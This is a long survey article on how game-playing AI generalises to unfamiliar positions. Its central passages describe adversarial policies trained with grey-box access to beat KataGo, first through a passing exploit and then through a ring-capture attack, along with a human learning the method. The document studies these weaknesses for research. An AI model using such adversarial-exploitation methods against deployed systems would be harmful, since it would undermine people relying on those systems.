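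Pawnless positions are rare in master games, but the gap between 0.4% and 20.2% doesn't measure the effect of unfamiliarity alone, because the two tests differed in other ways. Fluri and colleagues applied seven random rotations or reflections to each pawnless position and recorded the largest disagreement, which gave the engine more chances to fail. Networks of this type also receive the board from the point of view of the player to move, so swapping the colours hardly changes their input, whereas a quarter turn changes it completely. Training on ordinary chess doesn't reward a network for evaluating the rotated position the same way.

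Large errors also occurred on boards from real games. In one position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a rook move. Once Black had played that move, the estimate fell to zero, because the move allowed White to force checkmate. More search reduced such inconsistencies, but slowly. Eight times as many visits cut the number of failures by a factor of 3 to 6.6. When Fluri and colleagues used a genetic algorithm to evolve pawnless positions towards greater inconsistency, they found up to nine times as many failures as by random sampling.

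Passing these checks is only a minimum requirement, since an engine can make the same mistake on both boards. Testers can also easily mistake two positions for equivalent when they are not. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), which applies a left-right mirror test to language models, treats 349 of its 500 pairs as only approximately equivalent because the original position had castling rights that its mirror image could not have.

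### Chess without search

An engine that looks ahead can correct its network's mistakes, which makes it hard to tell what the network has learned. Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, therefore trained a network that chooses moves without looking ahead. It learned from about 525 million positions, each labelled with the move preferred by Stockfish, a leading conventional engine. The network was not restricted to legal moves.

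Researchers removed from a chess network's training data every board where a player had two bishops on squares of the same colour or more pieces of one kind than at the start of the game, such as three white queens. Such boards arise only when a pawn reaches the far side and becomes another piece. The researchers then tested the network on these boards and on several stranger kinds.

| Boards | Legal moves | Agreement with Stockfish's first choice |
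|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test positions | 100% | 56.3% |
| Too many pieces of one kind | 97.2% | 30.5% |
| Two bishops on squares of one colour | 97.6% | 30.6% |
| Chess960 starting positions | 96.5% | 22.7% |
| Two kings, 2–4 white rooks and 3–15 white knights | 90.2% | 2.0% |

The network's ability to follow the rules declined much less than the quality of its moves. This is plausible because a knight moves the same way whatever else is on the board, while a good plan depends on all the pieces together. On puzzles with only one good move, however, even move quality fell little when positions contained piece combinations excluded from training, with agreement dropping from 70.5% to 67.7%.

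The low figure for Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces on the back row at the start, is less worrying than it looks, because an opening position usually has several good moves and a sensible player will often disagree with Stockfish. The result on the boards full of knights is more worrying, because the network's move was among Stockfish's top ten in only 13.8% of cases. White may have dozens of legal moves there, so choosing at random would probably do about as well. But with that many knights against a bare king, a move that Stockfish ranks low may still win.

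The network's results in whole games depended on the opponent. On the website Lichess, where it played people and other programs, it earned similar ratings in standard chess (1550) and Chess960 (1571). In a tournament against five weakened versions of Stockfish, it came third of six in standard chess but fifth in Chess960. Mészáros and colleagues suggest that human players also lose their memorised openings when the start is shuffled, whereas Stockfish searches for a move in the same way in both games. If they are right, the network played worse in Chess960 but kept its Lichess rating because its human opponents played worse too.

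The network also played Horde, a chess variant that changes the rules themselves. White has 36 pawns and no king, and Black wins by capturing all of White's pieces. The network still made legal moves 96% of the time, but its Lichess rating fell to 1178, and it finished last in a tournament against weakened versions of an engine built for chess variants. It won 76 of 250 games as Black. These wins are weak evidence that it adapted to the new goal, because capturing pieces also helps in ordinary chess.

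### Random positions, for language models and for people

General-purpose language models learn chess only from the games and discussion in their training text. In *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026) tested them on 1,500 positions, divided equally into familiar, intermediate and strange ones. Each familiar position had occurred at least 1,000 times in a database of master games. The intermediate positions were reached by playing ten random moves for each side, and the strange ones were made by placing both kings and up to ten other pieces per side on random squares. The models received each position as a line of text and had to name the best move.

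Every model, from GPT-3.5 (2023) to Claude Opus 4.6 (2026), played worse on each successive group of positions. When the pieces were placed randomly, models that used little or no step-by-step reasoning did no better on average than a program that picks legal moves at random. They also proposed illegal moves much more often, although the rules are the same in every position. GPT-5 played better when it reasoned for longer, but each additional unit of reasoning brought a smaller relative gain on the unfamiliar boards.

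The comparison with random play needs care because Pleiss and colleagues penalised an illegal move as heavily as walking into checkmate, and the random player never makes illegal moves. A model could choose fairly well whenever its move was legal and still score no better than random play on average. The increase in illegal moves is firmer evidence, and they regard it as their strongest result. By contrast, the chess network of Mészáros and colleagues made legal moves on most of its strange boards. That network had trained on hundreds of millions of positions, so it had far more opportunity to learn how each piece moves regardless of its surroundings. But the two studies used different strange boards, and Pleiss and colleagues tested the newest models only at their lowest reasoning settings.

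People's expertise also depends on familiar arrangements. In a 1973 experiment, William Chase and Herbert Simon showed chess players a position for about five seconds and asked them to rebuild it from memory. A master remembered far more than weaker players when the position came from a real game, but not when the pieces were placed at random. Fernand Gobet and Simon later found that stronger players keep a small advantage on random positions, perhaps because a few familiar patterns turn up by chance.

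These experiments tested memory rather than play. A master can't rely on recognising a random board, but can still work out the moves one by one and wouldn't be expected to forget how a knight moves. The human results therefore match the decline in the language models' play better than the increase in illegal moves.

### Boards of another size

A network trained on one board size may be unable to process positions from another. If its last layer has separate weights for each of 362 moves, it fits only a 19-by-19 board. Convolutional layers apply the same small filters at every point, so a network that uses them throughout can process boards of many sizes.

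KataGo's self-play included small Go boards as well as full-size ones, so its strength on those boards doesn't show that skill transfers to a size it never met. Testing that would require training a network only on small boards and then having it play on large ones. Its local tactics would probably transfer best, since captures and eyes work the same way everywhere. Judgements that depend on distance should suffer more, because a ladder can run much farther on a large board and a group in the middle is farther from any edge.

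### Video games with small changes

Board games have exact rules, but a program that plays a video game from the screen has to learn which parts of the picture matter. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) altered classic Atari games to check what such programs had learned. They used a tool that overwrites values in a game's memory while the game runs. The first version of the tool, described in *HackAtari* (2024), offered 50 variations on 16 games, and the later one has more than 224 on over 33 games.

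Many of the changes make a game easier. In Freeway, where a chicken has to cross a road, one variation stops all the cars. In Space Invaders, another moves the protective shields sideways by one to three pixels, which players often fail to notice. In the tennis-like game Pong, the computer opponent normally follows the ball up and down, so the position of its paddle is a good guide to the ball's height. In the altered version, the opponent stands still after returning the ball. Programs that had learned to use the paddle as a cue then played worse, although the ball was no harder to hit.

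Blüml and colleagues compared programs with people on 15 games, using one variation of each. About 130 people took part. Each practised a single game for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15, and then played the variation for 15. People scored higher on the variation than on the original in 13 of the 15 games. Their scores fell in the other two, but clearly only in Ms. Pac-Man, where the variation changed the maze. The programs had trained on 200 million frames per game, which is more than five weeks of continuous play. Of the programs that learn directly from the screen, IMPALA held up best, but it lost over half its performance on ten of the 15 games.

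The study's design somewhat exaggerates the contrast. Blüml and colleagues chose the 15 variations partly because most programs did badly on them and the researchers expected people to do well. The participants also played the variation last, so some of their improvement may have come from practice. In a broader set of about 30 variations on 17 games, every type of program did worse, but IMPALA's average remained above the human reference score.

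They also tested programs that receive a list of the objects on the screen, with their positions and sizes, instead of raw pixels. Changes of colour hardly affected these programs. One type, based on simple decision trees, lost less than 30% of its performance on nine of the 15 games. But the object-based programs did badly on most changes to how a game works. For example, a program can identify the paddle perfectly and still rely on it instead of the ball.

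### Which changes do programs tolerate?

How different a board looks to a person poorly predicts how much trouble a program will have with it. Any chess player would notice three white queens or a shuffled back row, yet a network without search still made legal moves almost every time. A paddle that stops moving is a much smaller change, but it removed something a program relied on. Programs cope best when the relations they learned to use still hold on the new board.

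Mirror Go, in which one player copies every move of the other on the opposite side of the board, is rare in training but causes programs little trouble. Wang and colleagues explain that the strategy wins only occasionally because a long game gives a program many chances to play a generally good move that also happens to break the symmetry. The program doesn't need to detect the copying or have a special plan against it. Penrose's fortress is harder because having more pieces no longer helps predict who will win. The hand-built Go board is harder because a program must not make even one mistake.

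This suggests that what a picture made of stones depicts matters less than the problems it creates on the board. KataGo would probably have little trouble with scattered stones in the shape of a 7 once both players started to fight around them, provided the invented move history didn't distort its evaluation. A heart could cause more trouble if its outline is one connected group, because the group would form a ring, and even superhuman Go programs misjudge such cyclic groups.

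## How can a weak player beat a superhuman Go program?

Amateurs and professionals had played against KataGo and analysed their games with it for about three years, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, none of them had exploited its trouble with ring-shaped groups. The weakness became known in 2022, after they trained a second program solely to beat KataGo. Such a program is called an adversarial policy, or adversary, and the fixed copy of KataGo it trains against is called its victim. This adversary loses to beginners, but it wins nearly all its games against KataGo at settings where KataGo is far stronger than any human.

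### Training against a single opponent

During a game the adversary can only place a stone or pass, like any other player. Its advantage comes from preparing with a copy of the victim. It can give the victim's network any position and read the move probabilities and the estimated chance of winning, but it can't see the weights, the numbers inside the network that determine these outputs. This is called grey-box access, and anyone who can run a copy of a Go program has it. The victim also stays the same throughout, so it never learns from a defeat.

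Go is too large a game to play perfectly, so KataGo was bound to have weak spots. They could still have been very hard to find, because self-play tends to expose easy exploits and train the program to resist them. Beating KataGo also doesn't prove that an attacker has found a weak spot, since anyone with enough computing power could train a stronger Go program. Wang and colleagues therefore tracked how much computing power they used and checked whether players much weaker than KataGo could beat their attacking program.

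The adversary learns in much the same way as KataGo, but it plays against the victim instead of against itself. It trains only on positions from its own turns, because training on the victim's turns as well would teach it to imitate the victim.

The search also has to change. In self-play, a program can predict its opponent's replies from its own network, because the opponent is a copy of itself. The adversary's search uses two networks, its own and the victim's. On each walk down the search tree, it picks the adversary's moves with nearly the same scoring formula as KataGo, and draws the victim's replies at random according to the probabilities from the victim's network. If the victim has a 90% chance of answering some threat in the wrong place, about nine in ten walks that reach that position continue from the wrong answer, so a plan that would be hopeless against a competent player gets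 a high average value.

This prediction is less accurate when the victim also searches before it moves. Wang and colleagues tried a more exact version that runs the victim's whole search at each of the victim's turns in the adversary's search tree. If the adversary used 600 visits and the victim 4,096, one move could take about 2.5 million evaluations. For training, they used the version that needs less computation and treats every victim as if it played without search.

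Wang and colleagues started the adversary with random weights. Their rules did not allow them to copy the victim's weights, and they hoped a random start would lead the adversary towards the victim's weaknesses rather than conventional strong play. But a random player loses almost every game against KataGo, so the results give little information about which moves were better. KataGo's ownership target helps because the network can learn from it even in lost games.

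Wang and colleagues also trained the adversary on a curriculum of increasingly difficult opponents. KataGo's developers publish its old networks, so the adversary could begin against an early one. It moved to a later network each time it won more than half its games. Once it reached the strongest network, the researchers raised the required win rate to 75% and gave KataGo more search in stages, roughly doubling the visits each time. The curriculum that produced the ring attack had 28 stages, and KataGo used 131,072 visits per move in the last one.

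### Winning by passing

The first successful adversary wins with almost no fighting. It takes a small corner and leaves scattered stones in the much larger area that KataGo controls. When KataGo passes, the adversary passes too, which ends the game. Under the Tromp–Taylor rules, the stray stones stop KataGo's empty points from counting, while the adversary's corner still counts. The stones are not provably dead, because KataGo stops playing before its surrounding groups are secure.

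This adversary won 1,047 of 1,048 games against the strongest KataGo network of the time, which played without search. Training the adversary took about as much computing as one V100, a graphics processor common in AI research, can do in 20 days. That is 0.13% of the computing used to train KataGo.

In 250 games examined more closely, KataGo passed and lost 247 times, and won the three games in which it didn't pass. After its final move, its value network always estimated its chance of winning at above 99.5%. On average, the network predicted a win by about 135 points when KataGo was one move away from losing by an average of 86.

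A human might well pass in the same position, since players would remove the stray stones before counting and KataGo would win. Some critics suggested that KataGo passed because it had learned to play as people do, or because it was configured to. In that case, the attack would exploit a difference between two ways of scoring, not a flaw in the program.

Wang and colleagues reply that KataGo has optional features for playing under human conventions, but that they had switched these features off. KataGo receives the scoring rules as part of its input, and it had trained under the rules of these matches at least as often as under any other set. Wu estimated that at least a few per cent of the training data used these rules, and perhaps as much as 20% if one ignores differences that don't affect passing.

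The reply shows that KataGo made a mistake in the game it was playing. The critics still have a point, because KataGo's assessment that the stray stones could not survive good play was correct. Its mistake was to stop playing before proving this. The outcome wasn't inherently hard for a network to predict. The adversary's own value network, which had trained on such games, put the adversary's chance of winning at 98.6% late in the games, close to its actual win rate of 98.8%. Wang and colleagues conjecture that KataGo's estimate was so far off because these games look very different from those it played against itself.

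The attack is also of little practical use, because a small amount of search defeats it. When KataGo used eight visits, the ordinary version of the adversary won 15% of games, and the version that modelled KataGo's search exactly won 88%. The second version's win rate fell to 8% at 16 visits, and neither version could exploit KataGo at 32 visits or more.

### How a ring traps KataGo

Wang and colleagues then changed KataGo's code to stop it from passing while it still had a legal move outside its own provably safe territory. The adversary that relied on passing lost all 1,000 games against this patched version. The researchers then trained a new adversary against the patched version, and it learned an entirely different method that also works without the patch.

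Its aim is to make KataGo build a connected group that closes into a ring, and then to capture the whole group. This invented miniature shows the last stage of the attack, with KataGo as Black:

```
· ○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ·
○ ● ● ● ● ● ● ○
○ ● ○ ○ ○ · ● ○
○ ● ○ ○ ○ ○ ● ○
○ ● ● ● ● ● ● ○
· ○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ·
```

A ring of black stones surrounds seven white stones, and other white stones surround the ring. The ring and the white group inside it share one liberty, the empty point in the middle. If Black plays there, Black captures the seven white stones and the ring has room to live. If White plays there, White captures all 16 black stones. Rings in real games are larger and less regular, and they usually become impossible to save several moves before the capture.

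A Go expert on the team analysed one game. KataGo played Black with 1,600 visits per move. White opened poorly and soon fell far behind. At move 20, White began to build a small square group in one quarter of the board. By normal standards this group was dead. Elsewhere White played mostly on the second and third lines from the edge and left the centre to Black. The expert suspected that this helped White later, because a program already strong in an area has less reason to answer every move there.

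From move 74, White used the supposedly dead stones as the centre of a trap. Over roughly the next hundred moves, it drew Black into forming a ring around those stones, while other white stones gradually closed in from outside. At any point before move 189, Black could have escaped with a simple move that, according to the analysis, someone who had played for only a few months might find. Black played elsewhere, and after White played move 189, nothing could save the ring. The game continued for another 109 moves, but Black had no chance to recover.

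In most of these games, KataGo puts its chance of winning above 99% until shortly before the adversary captures the ring. Often the estimate collapses only one move before the capture. In some games, it swings wildly before settling on a loss. The adversary's estimates change more slowly and are less confident.

About 40% of the way through its training, the adversary was mostly attacking large groups that were short of liberties, whether or not they formed a ring. That worked against KataGo without search but almost never against KataGo with 4,096 visits. Rings became its main method soon afterwards, and it began to beat KataGo with strong search consistently only near the end of training. The adversary seems to need rings, since on boards smaller than 12 by 12 it did not build them and did not win.

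In a sample of ten games that the adversary lost to KataGo with 1,600 visits, it had always set up a ring or come within one stone of doing so. In four of them, it could have captured the ring at once or on its next turn but didn't, partly because its search treated KataGo as playing without search and so gave too little weight to the chance that KataGo was about to defend. In the other six, KataGo broke out or connected the ring to another group. It often did this with ordinary moves for finishing a game it was winning, so the escapes don't show that it had detected the danger.

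### How much does looking ahead help?

The adversary used 600 visits per move in all these matches. KataGo's visits ranged from none to ten million:

| KataGo version | KataGo's visits per move | Games | Games won by the adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the passing patch | No search | 1,048 | 100% |
| Without it | No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| With the passing patch | 4,096 | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| Without it | 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
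| Without it | 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| Without it | 10 million | 50 | 72% |

KataGo is superhuman with 4,096 visits, and ten million visits would take more than an hour per move on a powerful home computer. To finish the games in reasonable time, Wang and colleagues ran 1,024 lines of search in parallel, which makes KataGo somewhat weaker than it would be with ten million visits in sequence. Because the test had only 50 games, the weak player's true win rate could plausibly be between about 58% and 83%. Even 58% would be extraordinary for a player at beginner level.

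The adversary wins or loses by large margins because it gives up most of the board to catch one group. *Cyclic attack*, a page of game records on the project's website, lists wins over the ten-million-visit KataGo by 89.5 to 167.5 points and losses by 127.5 and 282.5 points.

Extra search helps KataGo. The expert examined ten games that KataGo lost to an earlier version of the adversary, and found the last position in each where KataGo could still have won. With 1,600 visits, KataGo had chosen a losing move in all ten positions. With 500,000 visits, it preferred a winning move in eight.

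The fully trained adversary partly compensates for heavier search by setting its traps earlier, so KataGo has to look further ahead to discover its mistake. The expert compared 25 of the adversary's wins against KataGo with ten million visits to 25 wins against KataGo with far fewer. KataGo's last chance to win came an average of 8.4 moves before the capture of the ring with heavy search, and 6.4 moves before it with light search. In five positions from games that KataGo had lost with a million visits, it still chose a losing move when given a billion. The team picked these positions because KataGo had gone wrong in them, so the result doesn't show how often a billion visits would fail, but it does make it unlikely that faster computers alone will solve the problem.

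Training the ring adversary took about 2,200 V100 GPU-days. This is roughly 14% of the compute used to train KataGo, or slightly less, because the figure for KataGo is a minimum. An earlier version used 7.6% and already won 94% of its games against the patched KataGo with 4,096 visits. Most of the compute goes to running the victim, which searches before every move in the later stages of the curriculum. The adversary's own network is tiny and needs about 1/48 as much compute as KataGo's to evaluate a position.

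### A circle of winners

The adversary needs so little computing power because it never becomes good at Go. Tony Wang, the paper's first author and a Go novice, beat it by 36.5 points as Black and 65.5 as White. According to *Human games*, another page on the project's website, he won by more than 250 points in both games against the adversary that relied on passing.

The team also let the public play the ring adversary on KGS, an online Go server. It played over 2,300 games in a month and reached about 17 kyu, a novice's rank. It was handicapped because its search still modelled human opponents as if they were KataGo. Wang and colleagues doubt that a better model of people would have helped much, because the attack depends heavily on the particular victim and can fail even against other versions of KataGo.

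Amateurs beat the adversary, the adversary beats KataGo, and KataGo beats professionals, who beat amateurs. The evidence that KataGo beats professionals was mostly indirect when Wang and colleagues wrote. ELF OpenGo, a program from Facebook's AI researchers, had won all 20 games against four of the world's top 30 players, and KataGo was stronger than ELF.

Ordinary ratings cannot represent such a circle, since they place every player on one scale. In the Elo system, a player who is d points weaker than an opponent should score

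1 / (1 + 10^(d/400))

of the available points. Wang and colleagues cite figures that put a copy of AlphaZero with 800 visits 2,099 points above GNU Go, an older program ranked at 10 or 11 kyu. The formula gives GNU Go about one win in 177,000 games. The adversary ranks below GNU Go, and KataGo with 4,096 visits is probably stronger than that copy of AlphaZero, so the adversary should do even worse. It won about 973 games out of 1,000.

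Researchers knew that self-play could produce cycles like rock-paper-scissors, where beating the current opponent doesn't mean being better against everybody. Czarnecki and others argued in 2020 that such cycles should become less common in games like Go as players get stronger. That may still be true of players who are trying to play well. But the adversary was trained to beat one particular opponent, KataGo, and KataGo could defeat every strong player it met in training without ever facing one that played like the adversary.

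### Other programs, and a person with no computer

Wang and colleagues tested whether the ring adversary exploits only one network's quirks by playing it, without further training, against two other programs that learned by self-play. It won 8 of 132 games (6.1%) against Leela Zero, an open-source program, and 5 of 142 (3.5%) against ELF OpenGo. The researchers estimate that both programs were playing at superhuman strength.

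The adversary's search still predicted KataGo's replies, so the other programs kept making moves it had not modelled. Even a few wins in a hundred is surprising, because the best human players almost never beat these programs and a player ranked at 17 kyu should have no chance, though that rate would be poor for a practical attack. The low win rates also don't show whether the other programs were less vulnerable to rings or the adversary was just bad at adapting to its new opponents.

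Kellin Pelrine, the Go expert on the team, provided better evidence by learning the method himself. He studied the adversary's games and then played without a computer's help. He would build a small group as bait, get the program to surround it, surround the resulting ring, and secure the capture before the program defended. He also had to hold enough of the rest of the board for the capture to win the game.

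In one game, he played White against KataGo with 100,000 visits. By move 36 he had built the inner group. By move 95 he had arranged the stones so that KataGo's best move was to fill the missing part of the ring. He had surrounded the ring by move 122, and KataGo resigned at move 210. Closing the ring was a good move at the time, but KataGo made a mistake by leaving it undefended afterwards.

Pelrine also beat Leela Zero when it used 100,000 visits, and won six of nine games against it when it used 4,096. He won 14 of 15 games against JBXKata005, a customised version of KataGo run by somebody outside the team. It was then the strongest program available to play on KGS. *Human games* reports that he also captured a ring in the game he lost, but the program had enough points elsewhere to win.

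He then gave the same program a handicap, which in Go means extra stones on the board before the game begins. He won after giving it three stones, then five, then nine. Wang and colleagues say that a human professional with nine extra stones would win practically every game against any opponent, human or machine. The extra stones surrounded his inner group, making the trap slightly harder to set up. By move 141 he had encircled the ring, but so loosely that the program could easily have saved itself. It didn't, and resigned at move 227.

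These games show that a person could learn the adversary's general plan from game records and adapt it to different programs without access to their outputs. The adversary had therefore found more than a particular sequence of moves that upsets one network. Other players have since used ring attacks against ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero, FineArt and SAI. FineArt is a closed-source program from the Chinese company Tencent, so the weakness is not confined to open-source software.

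### What a professional can do by playing well

A match in July 2026 indicates how strong KataGo is against ordinary play. Shin Jin-seo of South Korea, the world's top-ranked player, played three games against it in Seoul with a two-stone handicap in his favour. He lost the first and won the next two. The Korea Times calls this the first official series victory by a human over KataGo under these conditions. It also reports that the two stones gave Shin an 18.5-point lead and an estimated 99% chance of winning before KataGo's first move.

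The time limits also favoured him. *第三次围棋“人机大战”开打* (2026), an article in the Guangzhou newspaper 羊城晚报, reports that Shin had five hours for his moves. KataGo ran on four graphics cards, had 20 seconds for each move, and could not calculate while he was thinking.

In the first game, the human player, Shin, had trouble with an unfamiliar position. KataGo's second move approached a corner from an unusual distance. NOWnews' *AI讓兩子照擊潰韓國棋王！開場勝率99％無用 賽後認第二手就嚇到* reports that Hong Min-pyo, the coach of the Korean national team, said he had never seen such a move. Shin said afterwards that it had shaken him and upset his preparation. He kept his lead for a while, then tried to kill a large white group in the centre, failed, and resigned at move 245.

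Shin had a day off before the second game. His estimated chance of winning dropped sharply around move 160, according to 羅 (2026) in the Taiwanese ETtoday article *擊敗圍棋AI改寫歷史！韓棋手申真諝「3戰逆轉勝」*, but he won anyway. In the third game, KataGo again changed its opening. This time Shin stayed calm, avoided complicated fights and concentrated on territory. The Korea Times reports that his estimated chance of winning never fell below 95%, and he won by 11.5 points after 221 moves. Within four days, he had recovered from an opening that ruined his first game. A fixed victim facing the ring adversary cannot adjust between games, so it can keep losing in the same way.

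Many experts had thought a single win would be a success for Shin, and some analysts had suggested a human might need six stones. Three games are too few to settle the right handicap, and Shin said he couldn't be confident of beating KataGo consistently with two stones. But the match suggests that for the best human player, after months of studying the program and with plenty of time to think, the gap is closer to two stones than to six.

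Pelrine is a much weaker Go player than Shin, yet he beat a version of KataGo after giving it nine handicap stones. The comparison isn't exact, because the two men faced different versions on different hardware, and KataGo's developers had added ring positions to its training by then. But nothing in the reports suggests that Shin tried to build a ring. His match tested how well KataGo plays against good moves, not how well it plays against someone who has studied its weakness.

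### Ke Jie's advice to act stupid

In August 2026, Ke Jie, the Chinese champion who lost 3–0 to AlphaGo in 2017, reportedly told livestream viewers that people could now beat the best programs. The account comes from 凤凰网's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026), a user-uploaded post on a Chinese news site. The post includes no game record and is a much weaker source than the newspaper reports on Shin's match.

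According to the post, Ke said the way to win was to play like an idiot. He said people had set very weak programs against strong ones, then found that humans could do the same by playing messy moves that the strong program follows until it is slowly worn down. According to Ke, this works even when the human gives the program nine stones. He called it a bug rather than a win by real strength, and claimed he would certainly have beaten AlphaGo if he had known about it.

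Much of this resembles the research on KataGo. In that research, too, a weak program came first, a person then copied it, and Pelrine won despite giving KataGo a nine-stone handicap. But the post mentions neither rings nor the research, so Ke may have meant a different method. His claim about AlphaGo is also untested, because the version he faced was never released and nobody outside DeepMind can try the attack on it.

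Weak-looking play alone is not enough, at least against KataGo. Wang and colleagues tried several simple strategies, including random legal moves and moves that follow the edge of the board. The best one won 45% of its games as White against a version of KataGo that used no search, mostly because White receives bonus points for moving second. None worked well once KataGo had four visits per move. If Ke's method beats strong programs as reliably as the post claims, its messy moves must work for a more specific reason than looking bad.

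## Why do Go programs misjudge rings of stones?

Removing one stone from a large ring changes only the small patches of the board around the gap, but it can determine whether KataGo judges the group correctly. To tell whether a chain of stones closes, a network must combine information from distant parts of the board. Go programs also had trouble with two older problems of this kind, ladders and the liberties of very large groups.

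### Ladders

The outcome of a ladder, a zigzag chase across the board, can depend on a single distant stone. If the defender has a stone in the ladder's path, called a ladder breaker, the chased group can escape. The breaker can be ten or more points away with nothing in between, though in most positions areas that far apart have little effect on each other.

Wu's hand-written ladder code supplies four of the 18 grids in KataGo's input. Three mark stones that a ladder could capture now, one turn ago and two turns ago, and the fourth marks moves that would catch the opponent in a ladder. In rare positions, a player should chase a ladder that fails, because the threats along the way help to kill another group on the far side. A program with the ladder inputs searches such a chase less and plays these positions worse. Wu accepted this because ordinary ladders are at least a hundred times more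 common.

Leela Zero has no ladder inputs but can still read simple ladders. Researchers tested it on 50 pairs of boards, where one board in each pair had a ladder breaker and the other did not. Its policy network typically gave the move that continues the ladder a probability of about 40% without a breaker and 3% with one.

They then looked for where in the network this difference arises. Each of Leela Zero's 40 blocks produces 256 grids of numbers, called channels. The researchers ran the network on a board without a breaker, but replaced some of these numbers with those from the matching board with one. Overwriting a single channel in the first five blocks moved the output about 80% of the way to the output for the board with a breaker. Overwriting the next most influential channel moved it 16% of the way.

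Information in this network can travel at most two points per block. On one test board, information about a breaker needed at least four blocks to reach the ladder move. The channel distinguished the two boards almost as soon as that was possible. A convolutional network can therefore learn to carry a specific fact across the board.

However, Leela Zero learned something narrower than the rule a person would state. It has separate mechanisms for the four diagonal directions, and it judged ladders much worse when the chase began with unusually few or many stones already in place. The channel also responded nearly the same way after the researchers moved a stone so that there was no ladder to break.

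### The liberties of a very large group

A network needs only a small patch of the board to count the liberties of a small group. A large group may have liberties on opposite sides of the board, so the network has to work out which stones are connected and add up the empty points next to them without counting any twice. Leela Zero sometimes failed to detect that a large group was one move from capture.

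Three of KataGo's input grids mark the stones of groups with exactly one, two or three liberties. Once the input included liberty counts, Wu no longer found cases where the program missed a shortage of liberties. Wu also trained a version without any of KataGo's game-specific inputs and without two small rules about passing, and it needed about 1.55 times as much training to reach the same strength.

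These inputs only go up to three liberties. If a ring has eight, the network must estimate the number from the stones, and by the time the count falls to three, it may be too late to save the ring.

A player also needs to know how many moves a capture will take, which can differ from the number of liberties. For example, a group with two liberties can take three moves to capture if the opponent must first make a protective connection. Training a network to predict moves and results therefore encourages it to learn an approximate measure of how close a group is to capture, but does little to encourage an exact counting procedure that works for every shape.

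### Counting the same liberties again and again

In 2023, Wu proposed an explanation for the trouble with rings in comments on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, a post on the forum LessWrong. He compares a convolutional network to a game of telephone, because each layer can pass information only from one point to its neighbours. A simple way to count liberties under this restriction is to pass running totals along the group. If three liberties lie to the east of a stone and the stone has one of its own, it passes a total of four to the west.

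This method works for any group that branches without forming a loop, which mathematicians call a tree, because every running total starts at the end of one branch and stops at the end of another. A ring has no ends, so the totals can keep circling and count the same liberties again each time.

A small example shows the effect. Take 12 connected stones with two liberties, one next to the third stone and one next to the eighth. Let ℓ(i) be the number of liberties next to stone i. In each round, every stone receives a total from its left-hand neighbour:

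left(i, t) = ℓ(i − 1) + left(i − 1, t − 1)

All totals start at zero. One set moves along the stones from left to right and another from right to left, and neither reverses direction. Each stone's count is its total from the left, plus its total from the right, plus its own liberties.

If the stones form a line, the fifth stone receives 1 from the left and 1 from the right. The eighth receives 1 from the left and nothing from the right, and adds its own liberty. After at most 11 rounds, every stone has a count of 2 and the counts stop changing.

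Now join the two ends to make a ring. After 12 rounds, the total arriving from the left has passed every stone once and equals 2, as does the total arriving from the right. Stones without a liberty of their own therefore have a count of 4, and the other two have a count of 5. Each further lap adds 4 to every count:

| Rounds | Any stone in the line | Ring stone without a liberty | Ring stone with a liberty |
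|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| 24 | 2 | 8 | 9 |
| 36 | 2 | 12 | 13 |

The correct answer is always 2. The 20-block version of KataGo has 40 layers that pass information between neighbouring points, which is enough for 36 rounds if each layer moved the totals by one stone.

This example illustrates the hypothesis and is not a measurement of KataGo. Training sets each layer separately, so the layers may not all perform the same addition. The example also leaves out enemy stones and any liberty that touches two stones of the group, for which the rule would need a correction.

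The same error could affect eyes, with worse consequences. In the forum thread *Ars Technica article about go*, Wu, posting as lightvector, describes a procedure that walks along a group in every direction and counts eyes or liberties until it reaches a dead end. In a ring, it could count one eye twice. A group with two real eyes is safe whatever surrounds it, so a network that made this mistake could therefore rate a doomed ring as permanently alive. That would fit KataGo's estimates of above 99% shortly before it loses such a ring.

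### Why would training leave such an error in place?

To count exactly, a program must keep track of which stones and empty points it has already included. Wu points out that programmers make a similar mistake when they write code to explore a network. If they forget to keep a list of the places already visited, the code is shorter and works on networks without loops, called trees, but fails on networks with loops.

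lightvector estimates that large rings that are not already safe occur in fewer than 0.1% of ordinary games. In professional play, a notable case comes up only every few years. He adds that the wrong procedure often gives the right answer anyway, because many of these rings have enough eyes or liberties to survive. Small rings, such as the stones around a single eye, cause no trouble because they are very common and a few layers can cover them. Training therefore rewards the exact procedure only slightly more than the wrong one, and the exact procedure uses more of the network's capacity.

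One participant in the LessWrong discussion saw this as evidence against the natural abstraction hypothesis, the idea that different learners converge on the same basic concepts. A liberty is a very clear concept in a game with simple rules, yet KataGo seems to have learned only an approximation of it. Wu replied that there were two simple concepts to converge on, exact counting, which is more elegant mathematically, and adding up along the stones, which is easier to compute. Normal games contain very little data to distinguish them.

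### What supports the hypothesis?

The best evidence from KataGo's behaviour comes from comparing boards with and without a gap in the ring. Wu took positions that KataGo misjudged and edited them so that the surrounding group no longer connected back to itself, while the group inside was still trapped. The error disappeared across many positions. It made no difference whether most of the liberties lay outside the ring or between the ring and the stones inside it.

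The post had objected that double counting could not fully explain the errors, because KataGo solves simpler life-and-death problems in which a group has liberties on the inside. Wu replied that if the program handles inner liberties well except when there is a large ring, the ring is the likely cause. His comparison strongly supports that conclusion, but it doesn't show how the network goes wrong. A network that never added up liberties could also treat closed and open chains differently.

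Wu also gave test positions to Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and MiniGo, another independent copy of AlphaZero's method. All three badly misjudged rings, so an accident in the training of one network can't explain the problem. He was more than 70% confident that his account was broadly right, even if some details were wrong.

### What happens inside the network

Wang and colleagues compared the activity in KataGo's network for a position with a ring and for the same position with one stone changed to break the ring. The activity was fairly similar at layer 25, but a few channels differed strongly at layer 26.

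They also ran the ring position through a later KataGo network that had trained on examples of the ring attack. Its activity differed from the original network's in the same few channels that breaking the ring had changed, and in a similar way. This suggests that these channels have something to do with how the network judges rings.

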